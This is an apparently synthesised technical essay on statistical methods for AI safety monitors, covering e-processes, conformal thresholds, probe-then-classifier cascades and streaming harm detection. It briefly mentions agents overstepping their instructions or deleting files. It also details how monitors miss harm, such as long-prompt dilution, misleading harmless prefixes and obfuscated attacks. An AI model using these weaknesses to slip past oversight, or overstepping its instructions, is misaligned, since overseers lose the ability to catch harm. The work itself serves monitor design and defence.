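An e-process is a running measure of evidence that allows for any number of looks. One way to understand it, which Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, also use, is to imagine a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at each step that the output is harmful, at odds that would be fair or worse if the output were acceptable. Let $E_t$ be the gambler's money after step $t$. It is never negative, it starts at 1, and if the output is acceptable,

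$$\mathbb{E}[E_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to step } t] \le E_t.$$

The gambler can't expect to make money from an acceptable output, so a large gain is evidence that the output is harmful. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this evidence misleads:

$$P(E_t \ge c \text{ at any step} \mid \text{acceptable}) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. On acceptable outputs, the gambler's average final amount is at most 1. If the gambler reached 20 on more than 5% of acceptable outputs, those cases alone would bring the average above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. So an overseer that intervenes when $E_t$ reaches 20 interrupts at most 5% of acceptable outputs, regardless of their length or how often it checks them.

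If the gambler bets using the earlier probe's likelihood ratios, the money is multiplied by 12 each time the probe fires and by 0.42 at each step where it doesn't. The bet is fair because the probe fires on 5% of safe steps, so the average multiplier on a safe step is $0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 0.42$, or about 1. Two firings at the start of a run bring the total to 144, well past 20.

Like Wald's test, this simple version works badly for an agent that goes wrong late, because by then the gambler has almost nothing left to bet. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process. For a run of 200 steps, the gambler can therefore split the first unit into 200 equal shares and start betting a new share at each step. After a long stretch without firings, it then takes four in a row to reach 20. The CUSUM rule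 with a threshold of 4.6 needed only two, but it would have interrupted about four in ten safe runs of this length, while the split bet would interrupt at most one in twenty.

### When the odds have to be estimated

Ville's inequality holds exactly only if the bets really are fair for acceptable outputs. With real monitors, nobody knows the right odds. *E-valuator*, which monitors agents for task failure, estimates them from past runs. At each step $t$, a simple classifier looks at all the monitor's scores so far and estimates the probability $\hat g_t$ that the run will succeed. If $\hat\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, the evidence of failure is

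$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t} \cdot \frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

The system sets its threshold using a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest value of $\hat M_t$ in each run and picks a threshold near the top of those values. It doesn't rely on the threshold of $1/\alpha$ that Ville's inequality gives for a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, because $\hat M_t$ is only an estimate. For 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs, and for a limit of 1% it needs at least 299. With fewer runs, it sets an infinite threshold and never intervenes.

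The extra step seems to be necessary. A version that directly used a variant of Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Using the monitor's raw scores could be much worse. On one set of questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, stopping whenever the stated probability of success fell below 40% interrupted 60% of successful runs. *E-valuator* interrupted 31% of successful runs and still caught 78% of failing runs, while the raw scores caught 84%.

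Recalibrating the raw scores didn't solve the problem either. Calibration concerns the share of runs with a given score that succeed, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that ever get a low score. A well-calibrated monitor can therefore still interrupt too many successful runs, especially if it checks often.

### A simpler threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the accumulated evidence is needed at all. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time that a single safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold with conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled past outputs to limit an average error rate. If a threshold would have interrupted $k$ of $n$ acceptable outputs, it is allowed when

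$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit on false alarms. With 199 acceptable outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may interrupt at most nine of them. The reasoning is that if a new acceptable output is like the old ones, its lowest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200. The chance that it falls among the ten lowest is therefore 5%.

The researchers compared this rule with *E-valuator* on maths problems and two sets of harmful exchanges, giving both methods the same scores. The methods differed most on conversations in which people had tried to get harmful responses from a chatbot, with Meta's Llama Guard as the monitor. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, the simple threshold detected 32% of harmful conversations and *E-valuator* detected 54%. But the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier,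 after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for *E-valuator*.

These delays cover only the conversations that each method caught, so they don't show that the simple threshold was faster on the same cases. It may just have caught the most obvious ones. Comparing the methods requires combining detection and delay. If harm is spread evenly through a conversation, both methods let through 76% of it. For the simple threshold, that is all the harm in the 68% of conversations it misses and about a quarter of the harm in the rest. If the harm all comes at the end, as when a chatbot finally supplies dangerous instructions, the e-process method is better, because it prevents 54% of the harm instead of 32%. If most of the harm comes early, the simple threshold is probably better. The choice therefore depends on when the harm happens, which a false-alarm limit doesn't take into account.

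The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. On a second set of harmful answers, with an existing small monitor trained to judge unfinished text, both methods detected about 99.5% of harmful outputs after about 14% of the text. On maths problems, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate monitor with the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation. With false alarms limited to 30%, detection of wrong answers fell from over 90% to around 50%.

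### Stopping agents that are going to fail

Error budgets can also save money on agents that are heading for failure. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a system that learns readable rules from past runs. A rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. LeBet then bets on how often the rules fire, and intervenes when the accumulated evidence reaches $1/\alpha$.

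The researchers tested LeBet on a small coding agent, Ministral 3 8B, which solved only 22 of the 120 test tasks. They set $\alpha$ to 1%, so the evidence had to reach 100 before LeBet stopped a run. LeBet saved 34.46% of the tokens. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. With only 22 successes, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

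The gap between 1% and 13.64% is consistent with the paper's theorem, because $\alpha$ limits only one source of false alarms. The full bound also allows for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often, and for how much the learned rules would change with different training runs. Using $\alpha$ alone as an estimate of the false-alarm rate would therefore have been far too optimistic.

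Whether such a monitor pays for itself is a question about costs. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a simple test. Let $g$ be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task falls only if

$$g > m + r.$$

LeBet passes easily, since its rules take little computation to run and 34% is much more than 14%. The case for *E-valuator* is weaker. In one maths test, it saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the original accuracy. That leaves a margin of only two points to cover the monitor's own computation, even though the method kept to its false-alarm limit.

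*StopLoss* uses small models to read a coding agent's last three actions and their results, starting at step 5 and then at every third step. A large model can be better at spotting failure, but its checks can cost more than they save. In one setting, Claude Opus 5 avoided 16.0% of the running costs but its checks added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

### When new cases differ from old ones

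All methods that set thresholds from past runs assume exchangeability, which roughly means that a new case could have been any one of the old cases. The assumption fails if users bring harder tasks, the developer updates the agent, or someone tries to evade the monitor.

*StopLoss* shows how large the resulting errors can be. For each agent, Liang and colleagues set a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of successful runs in past data, then kept it fixed. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are collections of programming tasks.

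| Tasks and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one set of tasks and 27.8% on the other, Pro, at the same threshold. It was about equally good at ranking failing runs above successful ones on both sets, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the difference. One likely reason for the difference is that successful runs were longer on Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to fire. According to the paper, the 5% target is not guaranteed when conditions change.

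The same thing happens outside software. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies monitors for failing robots, found that one monitor set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%, while another produced 2.3%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in which monitors ranked cases well but gave no useful first alert at a low false-alarm rate. An overseer should therefore keep measuring false alarms after deployment, which it can do by having a person review a sample of the outputs it stopped.

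Lee and colleagues use no past data. Their method decides when a model can stop reasoning about a maths problem, which affects accuracy and the amount of computation. It tracks how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, and uses a betting test to detect when this signal rises above its own recent average. The same setting of $\alpha$ can therefore be used with any model or set of problems. But Ville's inequality limits only how often the method stops when the signal has no upward trend. It doesn't limit how often the answer is wrong, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that settles on a wrong answer can produce the same steady signal as one that is right.

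### A false-alarm limit does not price a missed harm

A monitor that never fires meets any limit on false alarms. Ville's inequality ensures that evidence of 20 is rarely a false alarm, but it doesn't show that 20 is the right place to intervene. Polson and colleagues make the same distinction and give the cut-off that minimises expected cost. In terms of the earlier costs, and if the only options are to stop now or let the output finish, the overseer should stop when the likelihood ratio reaches

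$$c^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{s}{L-s},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are harmful. The table gives this cut-off when stopping costs 10.

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Missed harm costs 100 | Missed harm costs 1,000 | Missed harm costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 101 | 10 |

A cut-off of 0.1 means the overseer should stop the output unless the evidence points fairly strongly towards safety. A fixed cut-off of 20 is too cautious in three of the nine cells and too permissive in the other six. An overseer that always uses a cut-off of 20 implicitly gives harm a weight that changes whenever the rate of harm does.

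The overseer could limit missed harms instead. Schirmer and colleagues show that their method also works in that direction, and *E-valuator* notes that its test could be reversed too. But this requires labelled harmful outputs, which are much scarcer than acceptable ones. To guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%, the simple threshold needs at least 99 labelled harmful examples, and with only 99 it has to catch every one. Anthropic's first test of auto mode had 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Even if the classifier had caught all 52, this method could not have guaranteed an average miss rate below about 1.9%. A strict limit on missed harms also causes many false alarms, as Schirmer and colleagues found on maths problems.

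A limit on missed harms also counts every miss equally. Deleting a folder that the agent can regenerate in a minute counts as much toward the limit as deleting the developer's documents. The overseer could set a stricter limit for commands that nobody can undo, which is probably the most practical compromise when the size of each loss is known only vaguely. But to decide how much stricter, the overseer still has to compare the two kinds of loss, at least roughly.

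## How do deployed systems decide which outputs get the expensive check?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind built two of the best-documented cascades, and both put a probe first and a language model second. Anthropic set a refusal rate, and Google DeepMind chose weights for different kinds of error. Neither started from an estimate of how bad a missed harm would be.

### A probe that scores every token

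*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to the "constitution", the written rules Anthropic uses to generate the training examples. The system reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. Its predecessor checked the two separately.

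The first stage is a linear probe on the activations from every layer of the model that is writing the answer. At token $t$ it computes a raw score, or logit,

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations and $W$ and $b$ are learned. A score above zero means that the probe puts the probability of harm above one half. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

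One odd token can produce a high score, so during training the system averages the scores over the last 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores +30, the average is about −0.9 and the probe doesn't trigger. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −3 to +3 when the harmful part begins, the average doesn't pass zero until the ninth harmful token. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

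The training labels cause a further difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange and the probe has to judge a prefix. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

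$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores.

If the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer have an averaged score of −3 and the last 50 have +3, the first half gets about 0.25% of the weight, so training barely penalises the probe for scoring it as harmless. If a safe answer has 99 positions at −3 and one at +3, that false alarm gets about 80% of the weight. This asymmetry makes sense for an overseer that monitors an answer as it streams, because one false alarm can end a good answer.

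Both changes helped in testing, and using them together worked best. Harmful answers got past the probe in about 1.4% of some 7,000 test exchanges, at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

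### What the second stage costs

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The system refuses if the final score is too high. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. That 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as false alarms.

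| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads every exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rates come from different weeks and models, so the small differences among the last three rows may mean little.

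The drop from 27.8% to 3.5% follows almost entirely from the price of the first stage. If the first monitor costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In the earlier two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is $0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433$. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating nothing would have reduced the average only to 0.333. Replacing the first classifier with a probe brings $c_1$ close to zero. With 5.5% escalated, the average becomes 0.055, 7.9 times lower than 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues measured a reduction of about eight times.

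A first stage that only triggers another check can tolerate many more false alarms than one that refuses. Anthropic has since added a monitor that depends on this. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how the software asks Claude, after each response, for a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

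A 1% false-positive rate would be intolerable for refusals, since it is twenty times the probe system's total refusal rate. It is much less of a problem when false positives are only queued for review. The review comes too late to stop the response, but it can still reveal a pattern of misuse. A classifier that agrees with another may still be inaccurate, because both may miss the same conversations.

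### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues studied a cascade of two monitors for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini, but the cascade results come from experiments that covered only prompts. They therefore show how to divide work between two monitors, but not how early either would detect that an answer is going wrong.

If $f_p$ is the probe's score, the cascade applies two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$:

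- if $f_p \le \tau_1$, let the prompt through;
- if $\tau_1 < f_p < \tau_2$, ask a language model and adopt its verdict;
- if $f_p \ge \tau_2$, flag the prompt.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The setting with the lowest error sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the exact best setting is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

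The lowest-error setting would be the best choice even if calls to Flash were free. Sending more prompts to Flash than that setting does increased the error, because Flash was wrong more often than the probe on prompts where the probe was confident.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never makes a rational decision maker expect to do worse, because the theorem assumes that the decision maker combines the new evidence with the old. Google's cascade discards the probe's score once Flash has answered, so calling Flash can replace a good judgement with a bad one. Anthropic's weighted score keeps some of the first judgement.

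### When the cheap monitor is confidently wrong

A cascade can't catch a harmful case that its first stage confidently lets through, because the case never reaches the second stage. Earlier probes made this mistake on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which were mostly computer code and ran up to a million tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
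|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging dilutes the signal. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01% of a plain average. Taking the highest value avoids this but gives a long prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cross the threshold by accident, which explains the 13.6%. The last design, which the researchers selected for their other tests, handles both problems reasonably well. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

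Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but it is trained differently and reads a different number of layers. Its 1.4% figure doesn't show how well it works on very long text, because the researchers cut those test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

### One threshold or two?

The theory favours two, because a check repays its price only in a middle band of probabilities. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove a version of this for verifying a model's reasoning, which is a matter of correctness, not safety. Let $W$ be a cheap monitor's probability that an answer is correct, and suppose that this probability is calibrated. Set the price of a perfect but expensive check at 1. The lowest achievable cost is then

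$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(1,\; A(1-W),\; RW)\big].$$

The three terms are the losses from checking, accepting unchecked and rejecting unchecked. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the shares of wrong and right answers. Accepting gives the lowest loss when $W$ is high, and rejecting does when $W$ is low. Any range where checking gives the lowest loss lies between them.

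A monitor that selects outputs for the expensive check needs to be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how often the monitor gives probabilities near 0 or 1. If 90% of answers are correct, a monitor that gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. A sharper monitor gives fewer answers intermediate probabilities, so fewer need the expensive check.

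Google's cascade has this two-threshold form. Anthropic's has only the lower threshold, so it escalates even exchanges that the probe scores as almost certainly harmful. In some of these, the classifier can't realistically change the outcome. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero, and the probe scores an exchange at 4. The classifier would have to score it below about −4.9 to prevent a refusal, so the call is wasted if the classifier never scores that low.

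The system wastes little computation by sending the classifier exchanges that the probe is already nearly certain are harmful. Only about five of every 550 escalated exchanges end in a refusal, so an upper threshold that let the probe refuse some of those five directly, and no others, would save less than 1% of the calls to the classifier. Near-certainty is also hard to reach when harm is rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the evidence has to be about 190,000 times as likely to come from a harmful exchange as from a safe one before the probability of harm reaches 95%. Anthropic therefore uses little extra computation by having the classifier check exchanges before every refusal, and the check protects users from the probe's extra false alarms on science questions.

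*StepShield* (2026) scores each step of an agent's run with fixed text patterns, at almost no cost. The system accepts the patterns' verdict if the score is at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and otherwise has a language model judge the step for $0.0003. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost of monitoring by the same proportion. Raising the share of rogue runs from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps sent to the language model only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

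That saving alone doesn't show that 0.40 is a sensible lower threshold. If the score were a calibrated probability that a step is harmful, skipping a perfect $0.0003 check at a score of 0.40 would make sense only if missing a harmful step cost less than a tenth of a cent more than stopping it. That isn't a reasonable assumption for a command that deletes files. The score is probably not a calibrated probability, in which case the thresholds need to be justified by measured errors as well as the number of calls they avoid.

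### Which cases to refuse under a fixed limit

Anthropic set the second-stage classifier in its earlier two-stage version to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when run on its own. With a limit like this, the overseer wants to catch as much harm as possible without exceeding it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the underlying problem in 1933. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of seeing evidence $x$ from a harmful output and $p(x)$ its probability from a safe one. Their lemma shows that, among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one that misses the least harm flags an output when

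$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > t,$$

with $t$ chosen to use up the permitted false alarms.

In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the lemma as a shopping problem in which the false-alarm allowance is the budget. Flagging outputs with evidence $x$ adds $q(x)$ to detection and uses up $p(x)$ of the allowance. The overseer should flag outputs with the highest ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ first and stop when the allowance runs out. The ratio at that point, $t$, is the shadow price, which is the extra detection gained per unit of a small increase in the allowance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the inverse ratio, $p(x)/q(x)$, which measures the false alarms incurred for each unit of detection.

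Suppose a monitor sorts outputs into four groups.

| Group | Share of harmful outputs | Share of safe outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 |
| B | 30% | 0.04% | 750 |
| C | 20% | 0.95% | 21 |
| D | 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

If the overseer is allowed to refuse at most 0.05% of safe outputs, it should refuse groups A and B, which would catch 70% of the harm. Refusing group C as well would catch another 20%, but it would raise the share of safe outputs refused to 1%.

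The limit also implies a range for how bad a missed harm is compared with stopping an output. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, refusing group B is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least 14 times as bad, and allowing group C makes sense only if it is less than about 476 times as bad. An overseer that uses a figure of 1,000 should refuse group C as well and accept twenty times as many false alarms. There may be good reasons for keeping the 0.05% limit, but it is inconsistent with treating a missed harm as 1,000 times as bad as a refusal.

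Google's error weights imply a price in the same way. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. They gave a weight of 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, where they were more willing to accept mistakes. At first sight, 50 to 5 makes a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But these are weights on rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the implied cost of one missed harm, in units of one false alarm on an ordinary prompt, is

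$$\frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a miss is therefore about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and if one in 10,000 is harmful, a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it after seeing how many harmful prompts got through. The new weight treats a miss as five times as serious, relative to a false alarm, as the old one did. For the probe design they selected, the change cut the share of short harmful prompts missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. People often find it easier to judge a pair of error rates than to decide in advance how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. They can then use the formula to work out the ratio their choice implies.

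### Which cases to check under a compute budget

A system should refuse the outputs most likely to be harmful, because ranking outputs by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm. It should use expensive checks where they improve the decision most. The next table uses the earlier example, in which a missed harm is a loss of 1,000, stopping is a loss of 10, and the check flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of safe ones.

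| Probability of harm | Number of outputs | Expected saving per check, before its price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.4 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.4 |

An overseer that can make only 100 checks should use them all on the outputs at 1%. A rule that starts with the highest scores would use its first 20 on outputs the overseer should stop anyway. With a limit of 100, the overseer turns down checks that would save 4.1 and makes checks that save 8.4, so it acts as if a check must save some amount between those figures to be worth making. If a check is in fact worth making whenever it saves more than 0.5, the limit is too low, and another 350 checks would be worth making.

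Kramár and colleagues use the same logic to find the best thresholds for each budget. They start by sending every prompt to the language model, then remove prompts from the two ends of the probe's ranking. At each step they make the removal that adds the least error per call avoided. Some removals reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong.

The method in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which describes itself as the first work to combine activation probes and language-model monitors in a cascade, sends on a fixed number of the cases about which the probe is most uncertain. Both this method and Anthropic's choose cases by the probe's score alone, but two cases with the same score can benefit very differently from a second check. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) give examples of how this can go wrong in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*.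 In one, the probe correctly rated a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the uncertainty rule sent it to the larger model, which wrongly rated it high-stakes. In another, the probe was confidently wrong about a question on damaging someone's car, so the rule didn't send it to the larger model, which would have got it right.

Their alternative is a second probe that predicts how much the expensive monitor would help. For a case $x$ with correct label $y$, the target is

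$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x),$$

the extra probability that the expensive monitor gives to the right answer. The overseer can't calculate $v$ for a new case, since it doesn't know $y$, but the second probe can learn to estimate it from past cases. The system escalates when the estimate exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on held-out data to keep the share of escalated cases within a limit.

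When allowed to escalate up to 35% of cases, this rule was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule if the second stage was a strong model, and 6.6 points more accurate if it was a weak one. The weak model was worse than the first probe on average, so most calls to it did harm. A fixed quota forces an overseer to run checks that it would be better off without. When allowed to escalate up to 80% of cases, the uncertainty rule escalated the full 80%, while this rule stopped at about 35% and did better.

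Pona and colleagues tested inputs, about half of them high-stakes, a far larger share than an overseer would see in ordinary use. Their measure also captures only part of the value of a check. It treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, and it counts greater confidence in a correct judgement as a benefit even when the decision stays the same. An overseer would need to assign a loss to each error and count only changes of decision. The estimates were fairly rough, with a rank correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual benefit for the strong model, but they were better guides than uncertainty.

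### Monitors that make different mistakes

A second monitor can't correct errors it shares with the first. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's than a smaller text classifier's did, even though all three had learned from similar data. The probe reads the activations of the model that is writing, while both classifiers read the text. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's let fewer harmful answers through than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, although the probe uses almost no compute. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

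The benefit can be large when the errors are nearly unrelated. Suppose two monitors are equally good, with scores that vary around one average for safe outputs and a higher one for harmful outputs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their random errors, averaging the two scores keeps the gap between safe and harmful the same and multiplies the variance of the noise by

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Suppose a monitor's average scores for safe and harmful outputs differ by five standard deviations of its noise, which follows a bell curve. If the threshold is set so that 0.1% of safe outputs cause a false alarm, the monitor misses 2.8% of harmful outputs. Averaging its scores with those of a second monitor reduces the miss rate only to 2.1% if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, but to about 0.1% if the correlation is 0.3.

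In a cascade, only the escalated cases get this benefit, because the classifier doesn't run on text that the probe scores below the escalation threshold. An overseer with two complementary monitors therefore has a reason to set that threshold low. Anthropic can do so with little extra compute, since each additional percentage point of traffic it escalates adds only a hundredth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

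## How early is harm detected, and what is missed?

A cascade can prevent harm only if one of its monitors detects the harm in time. Several research groups have built monitors for unfinished text and measured how much harm they catch. Some also measured how much of the answer the user had already seen when the monitor caught the harm. Researchers have also tested how soon a monitor can detect that an agent is about to act without permission.

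### Classifiers for finished text do badly on prefixes

The simplest way to monitor a stream is to run every prefix through a classifier trained on complete answers. Li and colleagues compared this approach with their token-by-token monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). The versions below have seven billion parameters and were trained on the same answers.

| Monitor | What it judges | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
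|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The finished answer | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | Every prefix | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| SCM | Every prefix | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The ordinary classifier flagged more than a third of harmless answers when applied to prefixes. It had many chances to raise a false alarm on each answer, and it had not been trained on unfinished text. SCM did much better because it was trained on labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers.

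The token labels are fairly crude. Li and colleagues collected about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. In a sentence about buying a knife for an attack, "buying" would get the same label as "attack". The researchers had tried two subtler methods, but neither gave reasonable labels.

SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers averaged about 415 words, so a typical user would have seen roughly 75 words before the stop. If harm is spread evenly through an answer, as the harmful words were in this data, catching 97% of harmful answers 18% of the way through would prevent about 80% of the harm.

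This test may make early detection look easier than it is, because SCM also reads the user's prompt, which gave it strong evidence before the answer began. Almost 99% of the harmful answers in the data came from harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless answers.

### Prefixes that mislead

A harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an answer begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, classifies an answer as unsafe if it refuses first and then complies. The opposite also happens, as in the overdose-prevention passage mentioned earlier.

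More careful reading can't remove this uncertainty entirely, because the same prefix can continue in different ways. If one in ten continuations of a prefix is harmful, the right probability of harm is 10% until more text appears.

A monitor can at least estimate what is likely to follow. In *FreoStream*, by Wang and colleagues, a verifier checks what the token-by-token guard flags. It predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer and then gives a verdict. To train the verifier, the researchers cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write the summaries and the reasoning. They discarded examples in which the summary didn't match the real continuation.

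The token-by-token guard is based on Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of guard models from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud explains that these models attach two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model and rate each token as it arrives as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that some policies allow the content and others don't. Wang and colleagues used the ratings from the eight-billion-parameter version as token labels for their own 0.6-billion-parameter guard. They then tested both versions and their own system on answers from GPT-4o.

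| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless content refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The verifier cut wrongful refusals by three-quarters and raised the share of attacks let through by only half a percentage point. It runs only when the guard would otherwise block the answer, so each call could change the decision. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a token-level guard scores all traffic and sends only flagged content to a slower reasoning model.

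The refusal rates come from test sets of deliberately sensitive material, so they would probably be lower in ordinary use. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. FreoStream let through about 2% of attacks that disguised a request as equations and code, but 27% of those that obscured the wording of both the request and the answer.

### Learning from whole answers

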